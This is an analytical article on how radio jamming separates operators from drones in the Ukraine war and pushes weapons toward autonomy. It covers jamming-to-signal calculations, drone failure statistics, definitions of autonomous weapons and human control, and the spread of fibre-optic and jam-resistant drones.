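# Communications jamming and the pressure to let weapons engage on their own

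## How jamming separates an operator from a weapon

A remotely piloted weapon is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that a person steers by radio, usually while watching video from its camera. Some carry munitions and return, while others are themselves the munition, such as the first-person-view (FPV) drones that pilots on both sides of the war in Ukraine fly into their targets. An enemy can attack the radio link instead of the weapon. Jamming overwhelms a receiver with stronger radio noise so that it cannot read the wanted signal. It is part of electronic warfare, the military use of the radio spectrum to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's electronics.

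Jamming in the middle of an attack makes the attack fail unless engineers have protected the connection between operator and weapon or enabled the weapon to continue alone. A weapon that continues alone may only hold course toward a vehicle the pilot has already picked out, or its software may look for a vehicle and decide to hit it. Since 2014, states at the United Nations have discussed weapons that make such decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says these weapons are expected to be used where communications are poor or absent.

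The defence journalist Kelsey Atherton wrote in 2018 that American drone strikes were possible only because the sky held no hostile aircraft and the spectrum was free of interference. Atherton expected enemy interference with the link between operator and drone to push such machines toward working on their own. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link a tether and treat it as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of these systems crash or drift off course once electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts the link.

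### The control link and satellite navigation

A remotely piloted weapon usually depends on radio in two separate ways. The control link carries the operator's commands to the weapon (the uplink) and sends video and data back (the downlink). The weapon also uses satellite navigation, such as GPS, to find its position. For this it only receives signals, which are very weak by the time they arrive from orbit.

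Jamming satellite navigation has different effects from jamming the control link. The survey *SoK* (2019) describes one experiment in which GPS jamming made drones drift, left them hard to control and disabled their return-to-home function. In another, researchers jammed the video channel, and the operator could no longer manoeuvre a drone that was out of sight. An FPV pilot who steers by the camera can therefore manage without satellite navigation but not without the control link. The reverse is true of a long-range drone flying to fixed coordinates.

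Spoofing is the sending of false signals, usually of satellite navigation, so that a receiver computes a wrong position. An enemy can in principle also send false commands over the control link. The survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) lists this, along with plain blocking, as a way to make a drone fail its mission. A successful spoofer can influence where a weapon goes, whereas a jammer only deprives it of information, and what it does next depends on how its makers programmed it.

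In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs imagines a state that jams GPS to protect its military headquarters from drones, one of which then veers into an apartment building. Nijs argues that the jamming counts as an "attack" under the law of war because the defender could foresee the physical harm, and that the defender must therefore weigh the risk to civilians. William Boothby, whom Nijs cites, argues instead that a defender who merely parries a weapon, without choosing where it lands, has not attacked anyone. Nijs also suggests that the attacker may have a duty to make weapons robust against known interference, for instance with a second means of navigation. Such a duty would give some legal support to weapons that rely less on radio, though backup navigation is very different from software that picks targets.

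### The steps of an attack

According to Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, human operators in all but a few systems use the link for flight control, terminal guidance, camera and payload operation, and navigation. The table lists tasks like these in the order they occur during an attack.

| Step | What the operator needs from the link | What could take its place |
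|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the area | Video and steering commands, if the pilot flies by eye | A planned route, with satellite navigation or another way of fixing position |
| Search | Live video | Software that scans the camera picture |
| Identify | Video clear enough to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one | Recognition software |
| Select | A command, unless the operator chose the target before launch | A choice made before launch, or a choice by software |
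| Steer to impact | Video and commands without a break | Onboard steering toward the target |
| Assess the result | Video until impact, or a view from another drone | Another aircraft or a later look, since the weapon has destroyed itself |

The steps differ in how much interruption they can tolerate. Twenty seconds of jamming does little harm to a drone that keeps flying straight on its way to the front, but at the end of the flight it may last the whole dive. Even in civil aviation, according to the survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), it is unacceptable for a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight to lose its command and video links for more than a few seconds. The survey adds that a more autonomous drone continues its mission after such a loss, which is far more serious for a less autonomous one.

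Target selection and steering to impact also differ in how much judgement they require. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or person, and it depends on the search and identification before it. Steering to impact carries out a decision that someone has already made. An engineer can automate the steering and leave target selection to the pilot. In newer drones, "terminal guidance" ordinarily means that the drone steers itself during the last stretch of flight toward a target that a person has marked.

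### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer's success depends on how strong its noise is relative to the operator's signal at the receiver. The engineering course text *Objective 3.10* compares this to a home crowd making noise while the visiting quarterback calls a play. His teammates cannot make out the words once the crowd is loud enough relative to his voice, and a noisy person near them interferes more than one across the field.

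Engineers express the comparison as the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. If the drone's antenna receives equally well from both directions and the two transmitters have antennas of equal gain (the degree to which an antenna concentrates power in one direction), then:

J/S = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

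Both distances run to the drone. Suppose that the operator transmits 1 watt and that a 10-watt jammer sits on the target, say on the roof of a vehicle. At the moment the link fails, the drone is 5 km from its operator. If the drone's radio can still read commands when the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, the link fails when

10 × (5 km ÷ jammer's distance)² = 100,

which gives a distance of about 1.6 km from the target. At 25 metres per second the drone has roughly 63 seconds still to fly. A better radio that tolerates a ratio of 1,000 keeps the link until 500 metres, or 20 seconds, from impact.

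The link lasts somewhat longer if the operator is 5 km from the target instead of 5 km from the drone, and the drone flies straight between them. The drone is then closer to its operator when the jamming becomes strong enough to break the link. With the weaker radio, the link holds until the drone is 1.2 km from the target, or 48 seconds of flight away. With the stronger one, it holds until about 455 metres, or 18 seconds.

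In either arrangement, the noise rises with the inverse square of the distance to the jammer, so each halving of that distance quadruples the noise, while the operator's signal barely strengthens. A radio that tolerates a hundred times more noise shortens the jammed stretch to a tenth of its length but doesn't eliminate it. Protecting the radio link can therefore keep the operator connected for longer, but if the jammer is on the target, the operator's commands can't get through all the way to impact unless they travel by something other than radio, such as a fibre-optic cable.

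The drone cannot keep to its last heading, because a target vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 200 metres in 20 seconds and more than 600 in 63. Someone or something has to keep correcting the course. By this point the pilot has usually found, identified and selected the target. The jammer interrupts the steering, which requires the least judgement, so designers automate the terminal phase before other parts of an attack.

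### What the formula leaves out

Often most of a jammer's power falls outside the drone's channel, although the simple ratio counts all of it. A defender who does not know which frequency the drone uses has to spread the noise over a wide band, and the drone's receiver takes in only a small part of it. *Methods for Calculating the Radio Jamming Zones of Jamming Transmitters* (Nahorniuk, 2026) works through a case from the war in Ukraine in which a 50-watt jammer protects a single object from an FPV drone whose operator is 5 km from the jammer. The noise covers a band 200 times as wide as the drone's signal. For a drone at an altitude of 20 metres, the jammed zone has a radius of only about 88 metres, a distance the drone covers in about three and a half seconds at 25 metres per second.

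In Nahorniuk's other case, a 100-watt jammer uses a directional antenna and a narrower band to concentrate its power. At an altitude of 50 metres its zone is 868 metres long, which takes about 35 seconds to fly through. Nahorniuk checked these results against known operating ranges, citing a manufacturer's product sheet, but reports no flight trial. They still help correct the round numbers above by showing that the time a computer has to control the weapon without the operator can range from a few seconds to about a minute, depending on equipment that the attacker may know little about.

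The form of the noise also affects a jammer's range. *UAV Traffic Management* reports an experiment by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, who built a jammer matched to the way particular drone radios transmit. At the same power, it worked at 2.4 times the distance of a sweeping jammer against one radio and 5.7 times against another. The ratio that a radio tolerates therefore depends partly on the jammer.

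Radio signals fade faster near the ground. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula for radios with low antennas in which signals fade with the fourth power of distance, because the wave reflected off the earth interferes with the direct one. If the worked example uses the fourth power, with all antennas at equal height, the link fails at 2.8 km instead of 1.6. A drone flying high would stay closer to the free-space case. The formula also assumes a smooth, flat earth, and real obstacles can disrupt a link as much as a jammer can. *Requirements and Technologies Towards UAM* (2020), on communications for urban air traffic, reports that a blockage can weaken a signal by up to several tens of decibels, and every ten decibels is a factor of ten in power. A drone that drops behind a tree line in its last seconds may therefore lose contact with its pilot even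 without jamming. A hill between the drone and the jammer helps the drone's operator, because it weakens the jamming instead.

Finally, the link runs in two directions, and a jammer can block one while the other still works. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook extract, states that only receivers can be jammed. The command receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is at the operator's station, so a jammer on the target is close to the command receiver and far from the video receiver. In the in-line version of the example, when the ratio at the drone reaches 100, the ratio at the operator's station would be only about 6 for a 1-watt video signal. Whether the picture survives that depends on the video receiver, which needs more data than a command receiver and generally tolerates less noise. A pilot may well keep receiving video for a while from a drone that no longer receives commands.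 The reverse also happens, and the pilot loses the video needed to direct a drone that can still receive commands.

### Autonomy and human control

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely cited definition is the US Department of Defense's, as set out by the Congressional Research Service. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. In a human-supervised version, an operator can watch and halt the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles therefore count as semi-autonomous, although nobody steers them after launch.

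These definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is or whether a link exists. A drone that loses contact with its pilot 500 metres out and homes in on the truck the pilot marked is semi-autonomous. If it loses the truck in smoke and picks another by itself, it has acted as an autonomous weapon, though it may be using the same camera and much of the same software.

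Writers use these categories inconsistently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says people routinely conflate them. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include command software that assigns targets to other weapons. They also write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but a few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as autonomy. Bondar and Mande's "end-to-end" autonomy includes planning the route and choosing how to strike, but a weapon can select and engage a target while doing much less. The US wording may also change,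 since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

Human control is harder to define than autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service stresses this does not mean manual control of the weapon. Delegates in the UN talks use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners have preferred "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) breaks that phrase into three requirements: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge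 that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training together ensure effective control.

None of the three requirements depends on a working link at the moment of impact. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though the pilot has seconds to decide, relies wholly on sensors and computers for information, and leaves the missile to guide itself. After a link is lost, the operator knows only what the last good picture showed, and nobody can call the weapon off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. If the weapon flies for three seconds without a link, that risk is about the same as with a shell already in the air. If it flies for an hour toward an area where something hostile is likely to be parked, the second requirement becomes hard to meet.

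Whether a human can keep control of a weapon under jamming therefore depends on which link is lost and when, who chooses the target, how long passes between the last human decision and impact, and what the weapon does if it cannot find its target. These factors differ from weapon to weapon. In the worked example, the drone with the better radio loses its command uplink 500 metres out, when the pilot has already chosen the vehicle and 20 seconds remain before impact. What the drone does if it cannot find the vehicle depends on its programmed lost-link behaviour. It might climb and try to regain contact, crash in an empty field, fly on along the same line, or look for something else to hit.

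## First-person-view drones in Ukraine: what jamming costs

An ordinary FPV drone has almost no backup when its control link fails. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes the drones that Ukrainian forces used while he served as a foreign volunteer on an attack team in the Donbas. To keep them cheap, their makers left out a compass, satellite receiver and inertial navigation. The pilot navigated by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator. The pilot also chooses the target and steers until impact, so while the link holds, the last human decision comes almost immediately before the strike.

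The link often fails late in the flight, near a jammer or close to the ground. Pilots who expect this sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way, which works poorly against a doorway or a cellar entrance. Otherwise the drone crashes. It cannot search for the target again or pick another one. The attacker therefore loses the attack, but the drone makes no decision of its own. Soldiers, officials and researchers have tried since 2022 to estimate how many attacks are lost to jamming, but their percentages measure different things.

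### Losses and failures

Ukraine lost 90 per cent of the drones it flew before July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare, according to operational data in The Spectator Australia. Many were reconnaissance aircraft meant to return, and the figure is the share eventually lost, over however many flights each made. The average quadcopter lasted three flights, counting losses from all causes, and one that went down on its third may have sent back useful video on all three. Only about a third of Ukrainian drone missions in the early phases of the war achieved their purpose. By the spring of 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, of all types and from all causes.

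Loss rates like these are not useful for FPV drones, because an FPV drone destroys itself when it succeeds. A better measure is how many reach their targets. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats a Russian counter-drone unit's claim, reported by the newspaper Izvestia, that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones around Bakhmut never reached their targets. The unit was describing its own success and is unlikely to have known how many drones the Ukrainians launched. It also attributed the failures to distance and terrain, although the headline mentions only electronic warfare.

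According to a Small Wars Journal article, 16,000 to 17,000 small drones are launched each day, and 80 to 90 per cent do not complete their missions. These failures include drones that defenders shot down or jammed, as well as drones that broke down or failed in some other way. The article notes that Oryx, a database of equipment losses in the war, never counted small drones, so both numbers are presumably estimates.

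### One team's sorties

Jajcay kept statistics on his own team's sorties over six months in 2024 and 2025, in what he calls one of the hottest sectors of the front, and sorted the failures by cause. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone hit its intended target and exploded.

| Outcome | Share of sorties flown |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
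| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| The team's own side jammed the drone without warning | about 3% |
| Another drone on the same channel interfered | at least 3% |
| Everything else, including pilot error, terrain and dead batteries | about 10%, by subtraction |

If each sortie is counted only once, enemy jamming accounts for 31 of the 57 failures in every hundred sorties, or just over half. Including friendly jamming and interference from other drones raises the share to about 65 per cent.

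If the enemy's jammers had been switched off, and the 31 jammed sorties had then failed for other reasons as often as the remaining 69 did, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 per cent. Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500, so each hit would have cost roughly $800 instead of $1,160.

Jamming may have had a larger effect than the count shows, because the count leaves out every request that the team turned down. When Jajcay includes those, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that the team refused between 30 and 53 per cent of requests. He lists weather, technical problems and electronic interference among the reasons but does not say how many refusals each caused. Ukrainian jammers also grounded the team for hours at a time. The team usually received notice, and the 3 per cent in the table covers only the occasions when it did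 not.

The 31 per cent figure may also overstate the effect of jammers on a sensibly run unit. Jajcay writes that it could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly working in the target area. Many of the lost attacks also mattered little. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck, and less than a tenth of missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could deliver. Jajcay does not give the total number of sorties, so readers cannot tell how much of the result is due to chance.

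### Failures that resemble jamming

A pilot whose picture breaks up may not know whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, a failing video transmitter or another team's drone on the same channel, so whoever keeps the log probably has to guess in some cases. All of these were common in Jajcay's sector. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. As many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one to come free. Jajcay calls the unreliable radio link, a broader problem than jamming, by far the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones.

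A drone loss can also have more than one cause. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, reports that attacks on drone pilots have pushed them further from the front. This shortens the drones' reach and helps the jammers. By the free-space formula above, if the pilot is twice as far from the drone, the same jammer can cut the link from twice as far away. The unit would log the loss as jamming, although the strikes that drove the pilot back also contributed.

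Commanders sometimes choose to accept the disruption that friendly jamming causes. Watling describes Ukrainian assaults in which advancing troops need heavy jamming to keep Russian drones off them. The jamming also disrupts Ukrainian FPV drones, so commanders rely on unguided artillery during that phase. When units fail to coordinate, he writes, they inevitably disable their own side's systems. Jajcay saw this on a small scale when infantry heard a drone and switched on their portable jammers without waiting to learn whose it was.

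Many failures have nothing to do with radio. According to Watling, FPV drones do not work in bad weather, are fairly easy to shoot down or protect a position against, and carry a warhead too small for many kinds of target. A suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and remain repairable. Jajcay reports that experienced pilots routinely miss or fly into trees and power lines. Few of his team's drones had cameras that worked in the dark, which lasts 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter.

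Weather can have as large an effect as anything in Jajcay's table. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, gives daily counts from the Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's drone branch. On 13 November 2026, in fog, the count of Russian soldiers hit fell to 437 from 688 the day before, a drop of 36 per cent. Russian troops were attacking toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk under cover of the fog, so a shortage of targets probably doesn't explain the drop. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that several days of fog a year earlier let a Russian column advance on Pokrovsk when drones would normally have destroyed it.

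Ukraine's physical defences have also grown. UK Defence Journal (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its forces had neutralised more than 260,000 Russian drones since the start of 2026, and that the interception rate had risen during the year. About three-quarters of these drones were fixed-wing, and the ministry's total does not separate those stopped by jamming from those stopped by guns or interceptor drones.

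### The contest over frequencies

In 2023, most FPV radios worked in two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, the frequencies in use ranged from a low of 300 to 400 megahertz to a high of 1,200, according to Molloy, who interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, manufacturers and specialists.

Spreading a jammer's power over a wider range of frequencies puts less noise into each channel. Suppose a jammer spreads its power evenly over a 50-megahertz range that includes both of the old bands. If it spreads the same power over the 900 megahertz between 300 and 1,200, the noise in each channel falls to an eighteenth. In free space, the radius of the jammed zone shrinks with the square root of the noise, so a radius of 400 metres becomes about 94. Defenders can restore the original radius by using more jammers, each covering part of the spectrum, but Molloy finds that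 the forces at the front do not have enough of them, which leaves persistent gaps in coverage.

A drone unit with mounting losses switches to a band that the local jammers miss, and its hit rate recovers until the defenders find the new frequency and adapt their jammers. The unit then has to switch again. Finding the frequency was easy while drones sent analogue video, and a defender who knew the channel could use an ordinary receiver to watch the video and see where the drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies make interception harder, but they were still rare when Jajcay served. According to RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike*, a drone system needs new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks.

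Six months of sorties could therefore include between two and four rounds of this contest, and a single average does not show how results varied between them. A team that averages a 43 per cent hit rate may achieve that every week, or it may hit 70 per cent of the time when its frequencies are clear and 16 per cent when they are not. Jajcay's experience suggests the uneven pattern, since flying became practically impossible while enemy jammers were on, but the enemy could not leave them on indefinitely because they also stopped its own drones.

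The effect of jamming varies from place to place and over time. Watling writes that jamming can effectively close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPV drones. He notes that armies have largely replaced big jamming vehicles with scattered antennas and modular parts that crews can swap quickly. Two neighbouring brigades with different radios may have quite different success rates on the same day, and a brigade that did well in spring may do badly by midsummer with the same equipment.

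### Official counts in 2026

The largest numbers come from Ukrainian commands and ministries. Between September and November 2026, the Unmanned Systems Forces flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets, according to their commander, Robert Brovdi, whose figures appear in the Ukrainian news site h.ua's report *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці* (2026). Dividing targets by missions gives 43 per cent, the same as Jajcay's hit rate, but the match is almost certainly a coincidence. Brovdi's figures cover every type of drone, including long-range aircraft that struck more than 2,500 km away. A bomber that drops several munitions can hit more than one target in a mission, and several FPV drones may hit the same vehicle. Brovdi does not explain why some missions hit nothing.

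The same force can be compared roughly with itself a year earlier. In its first seven months, from June 2025, it reported about 832,000 sorties and 168,000 targets hit, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage*. That is 20 targets per hundred sorties, including reconnaissance flights. The equivalent figure for autumn 2026 is 26. Better radios, a larger share of strike flights or a greater number of exposed Russian soldiers could explain the rise.

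Cable-guided drones complicate any such comparison because jammers cannot cut them off. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine as a whole still relies on them far less than Russia does. An average for 2026 therefore includes both jammable and unjammable drones, in proportions that vary by service.

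Ukrainian drones of all kinds had hit more than 2 million targets in 2026 by mid-November, and the October total of over 257,000 was nearly two and a half times January's, according to defence ministry figures in h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026). The figures cover hits but not launches, so they don't show whether drones failed less often. Hits would grow just as much if a force flew two and a half times as many drones with the same failure rate.

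Ukraine's reward system for drone units also affects what they record. Each verified hit earns a unit points that it can exchange for drones, jammers and other equipment (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026). Crews therefore have much more reason to document a hit than a drone that vanished behind a tree line. Officials check the hits against entries in Delta, the military's battlefield data system, but a verified hit may only damage its target. After reviewing Ukrainian intelligence assessments, Watling reports that drones destroyed about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many of the damaged guns.

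### Is jamming the main cause of failure?

Jamming was probably the main cause of failure for cheap analogue FPV drones in a heavily jammed sector in 2024 and 2025. It brought down three times as many of the team's drones as dud warheads did, and no other cause that Jajcay measured came close. Early data on reconnaissance drones also support this conclusion. But applying his 31 per cent figure to the whole front would be a mistake, as would applying it to 2026, when radios, jammers and the share of cable-guided drones had all changed. The failure rates of 80 or 90 per cent are no better a guide, because they do not separate jamming from other causes.

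Independent counts are scarce, and outside researchers depend on what units are willing to show them. Watling and Reynolds based *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* on visits to five brigades and several assault units in late 2024 and early 2025, and they describe it as field notes, not an academic study. Armies also have reason not to publish failure rates by frequency and sector, because the enemy could use them to learn which jammers work.

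A controlled comparison would need the same crews to fly radio-controlled and cable-guided drones in the same sector, on the same days and against the same kinds of target, so that fog, gunfire and dud warheads affected both types equally. The difference in hit rates would still reflect more than jamming, because terrain and crowded frequencies disrupt radio but not cable, and cables can snag. So crews would also have to record when enemy jammers were on. The National Guard uses cable on 70 per cent of its drones and may already have most of the records needed.

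## Fibre-optic cable and jam-resistant radio

If an army can keep its operators connected to their drones, it doesn't need to hand decisions to software because of jamming. The most reliable way to do this so far is with a fibre-optic cable. The drone carries a spool of bare glass fibre, about as thin as a hair, which unwinds in flight. Because the spool is on the drone, the fibre stays where it falls instead of dragging through the trees. A converter at each end turns electrical signals into light and back. According to Forces News (2026), the fibre carries the pilot's commands, high-resolution video and readings from the drone's instruments.

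A jammer's radio waves do not affect the light in a fibre-optic cable. The jamming-to-signal ratio is therefore zero however powerful or close the jammer is, and the pilot can steer the drone all the way into the jammer's antenna. The drone also sends out no radio signal for the defender to detect. The light fades slowly, by about a twentieth per kilometre in ordinary telecommunications fibre, so a tenth of it is left after 50 km. The weight of the spool and the risk of the cable breaking limit the range long before the fading does.

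The pilot of a cabled drone chooses the target and can change course or abort until impact. If the target has gone, the pilot can look for another. The link fails only if the fibre breaks. Makers usually leave out the radio, so the drone then cannot receive commands and most likely crashes.

The cable also works where radio would fail even without jamming. Soldiers told Molloy that they fly cabled drones down hallways and stairwells and into basements. Others land them beside a road, watch through the camera and take off when a vehicle appears. Terrain would often block the signal to a radio drone on the ground, and the drone would then need software to recognise the vehicle. With a cable, a person decides whether to attack, perhaps hours after launch.

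### What the cable costs

The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), which leaves less weight for the warhead or battery. It also shifts the drone's balance. Pilots have to fly slowly through woods so that the fibre doesn't catch. One of Molloy's interviewees said that in the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones slowed down so much that Ukrainian soldiers spotted them and shot them down with shotguns.

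In January 2026 most units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 km. Molloy reports later flights of 40 to 50 km, and Russian flights of up to 65 km. According to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026), a Chinese company now offers reels of up to 100 km in Russia, but a drone still has to lift the reel and reach its target without breaking the fibre.

Price matters more than range for most attacks. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that a 50 km spool of fibre cost about $2,500 in May, up from about $300, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If price is proportional to length, 15 km of fibre went from $90 to $750. Adding that fibre to a $350 drone brings the total to $1,100, so the drone has to hit just over three times as often as a radio drone to cost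 the same per hit.

A cabled drone cannot break even in a sector where radio drones hit 43 per cent of the time, as Jajcay's did. Where jamming holds radio drones to one hit in six, the cabled drone breaks even if it hits slightly more than half the time. At the old price, it only had to hit about a quarter more often than a radio drone. Commanders may still pay extra to hit a valuable target such as a jammer. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone ahead to destroy the jamming station so that the others could follow.

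Russia and Ukraine both import most of their fibre from China, often from the same suppliers. Russia also has its own plant at Saransk, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Russia buys its spools ready-wound, while Ukrainian firms wind their own on mostly homemade machines. It adds that a kink or uneven tension during winding ruins the spool, and a brief power cut can spoil a batch. One Ukrainian crew made several supply runs under fire to fetch drones that turned out to be defective.

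### The spread of cabled drones since 2024

Molloy writes that the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov first documented a Russian fibre-optic drone on 7 March 2024, and that Ukrainians copied it about a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that rate, 15 km would have cost $30,000.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, they helped make Ukraine's position in Kursk unsustainable before its forces withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, a ratio the analysis calls unprecedented. The drones clearly contributed to these losses, but the ratio doesn't isolate their effect, because Ukrainian troops in Kursk also depended on a few exposed roads. The analysis's count of fibre-optic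 attacks is also limited to videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish.

Ukraine has since caught up in numbers. Its forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025 and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. At 15 km of fibre each, the 2026 deliveries would have taken about 5 million km.

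Published estimates of the share of drones that use fibre-optic cable don't all count the same kinds of drone. In January 2026 a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones were at most 15 per cent of all drones along the front. In April UNITED24 Media reported that Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office, had put them at 32 per cent of the strike drones Ukraine used daily and 24 per cent of those Russia used. He also said Ukraine was using 1.3 times as many strike drones as Russia, so by his figures it was flying about 1.7 times as many fibre-optic ones.

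This is hard to reconcile with the Kyiv Independent's statement a month later that Ukraine relies on cable far less than Russia. Palisa at least gives numbers, though he speaks for one side. The 70 per cent that Vivdych reported in September covers only the National Guard. None of these figures measures how often a cabled drone hits its target.

Russia is now putting fibre-optic cable on larger drones. In November 2026 Beskrestnov reported wider use of cabled Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones that fly at about 50 metres and reach up to 30 km, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A year earlier, according to the Institute for the Study of War, he had warned that the cable would reduce the Molniya's warhead and range. Fibre-optic drones have also been used outside Ukraine. In Lebanon, Hezbollah's use of them exposed a gap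 in Israel's defences, according to Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026).

Defenders have to destroy a cabled drone physically, because jamming cannot affect the cable. *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, quotes an air-defence commander who gives electronic warfare a 50-50 chance against Ukraine's cabled heavy drones. That estimate makes sense only if those drones also use radio for something, such as satellite navigation. The commander's unit also uses guns and FPV drones against them.

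Cable may also make conditions worse for the remaining radio drones, because an army that flies mostly cable-controlled drones has less need to switch off its jammers to protect its own.

### Making radio harder to jam

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels many times a second in an order the enemy doesn't know, so a jammer has to spread its power over all of them. Other spread-spectrum radios use a code to spread the signal across a wide band. The receiver uses the same code to compress the signal again, while the noise stays spread out.

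Either method raises the noise a radio can tolerate by a factor of roughly the width of the whole band divided by the width the data needs. Commands need much less width than video and so gain more tolerance, which means the picture may fail while the commands still get through. A defender can respond with more power, or with a jammer that finds each hop quickly enough to follow it. The jammer that Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec matched to particular drone radios had a similar advantage.

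A directional antenna on the drone can favour signals from the operator behind it over noise from the jammer ahead. It helps less if the drone turns during its dive, or if a second jammer lies in the operator's direction. On the ground, a directional antenna concentrates the operator's transmitting power. One soldier told Molloy that better antennas and signal boosters extend the range of an off-the-shelf Mavic quadcopter from 3 km to 15 km when nobody is jamming. In free space, a fivefold increase in range takes 25 times the signal power. A booster also makes the operator easier to locate.

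A relay drone repeats the operator's commands from closer to the weapon and has a line of sight over hills. The table applies each of these measures to the earlier worked example. In that example, the operator's 1-watt transmitter is 5 km from the weapon, a drone flying at 25 metres per second. A 10-watt jammer is on the target, and the drone's radio tolerates a ratio of 100.

| Change to the example | Distance from target when the link fails | Flight time left |
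|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 km | 63 s |
| Antenna favours the operator over the jammer by 10 to 1 | 500 m | 20 s |
| A 1-watt relay 1 km from the drone | 316 m | 13 s |
| Commands hop over 50 channels and the jammer must cover them all | 224 m | 9 s |
| All three | 14 m | 0.6 s |
| All three, against a 1,000-watt jammer | 141 m | 6 s |

The distance never reaches zero, but 0.6 seconds hardly matters, since the drone's momentum will carry it into the target. Good radio can therefore do nearly as well as cable against a small jammer. The defender can respond with a bigger jammer, which a vehicle with a generator can power more easily than a drone can carry a better radio. But a 1,000-watt jammer is easy to find, and Ukrainian forces appear to use munitions that home in on jamming signals (Swope, 2024, *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*).

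The table leaves out a weakness of the relay, which must receive the operator's commands before it can repeat them. If the relay hovers in line between the operator and the drone, it is 4 km from the operator and 1.3 km from the jammer when the drone's link fails. The ratio at the relay is about 92, just below the limit of 100. Unless the relay has a better antenna or a separate frequency, the defender can cut off the weapon by jamming the relay.

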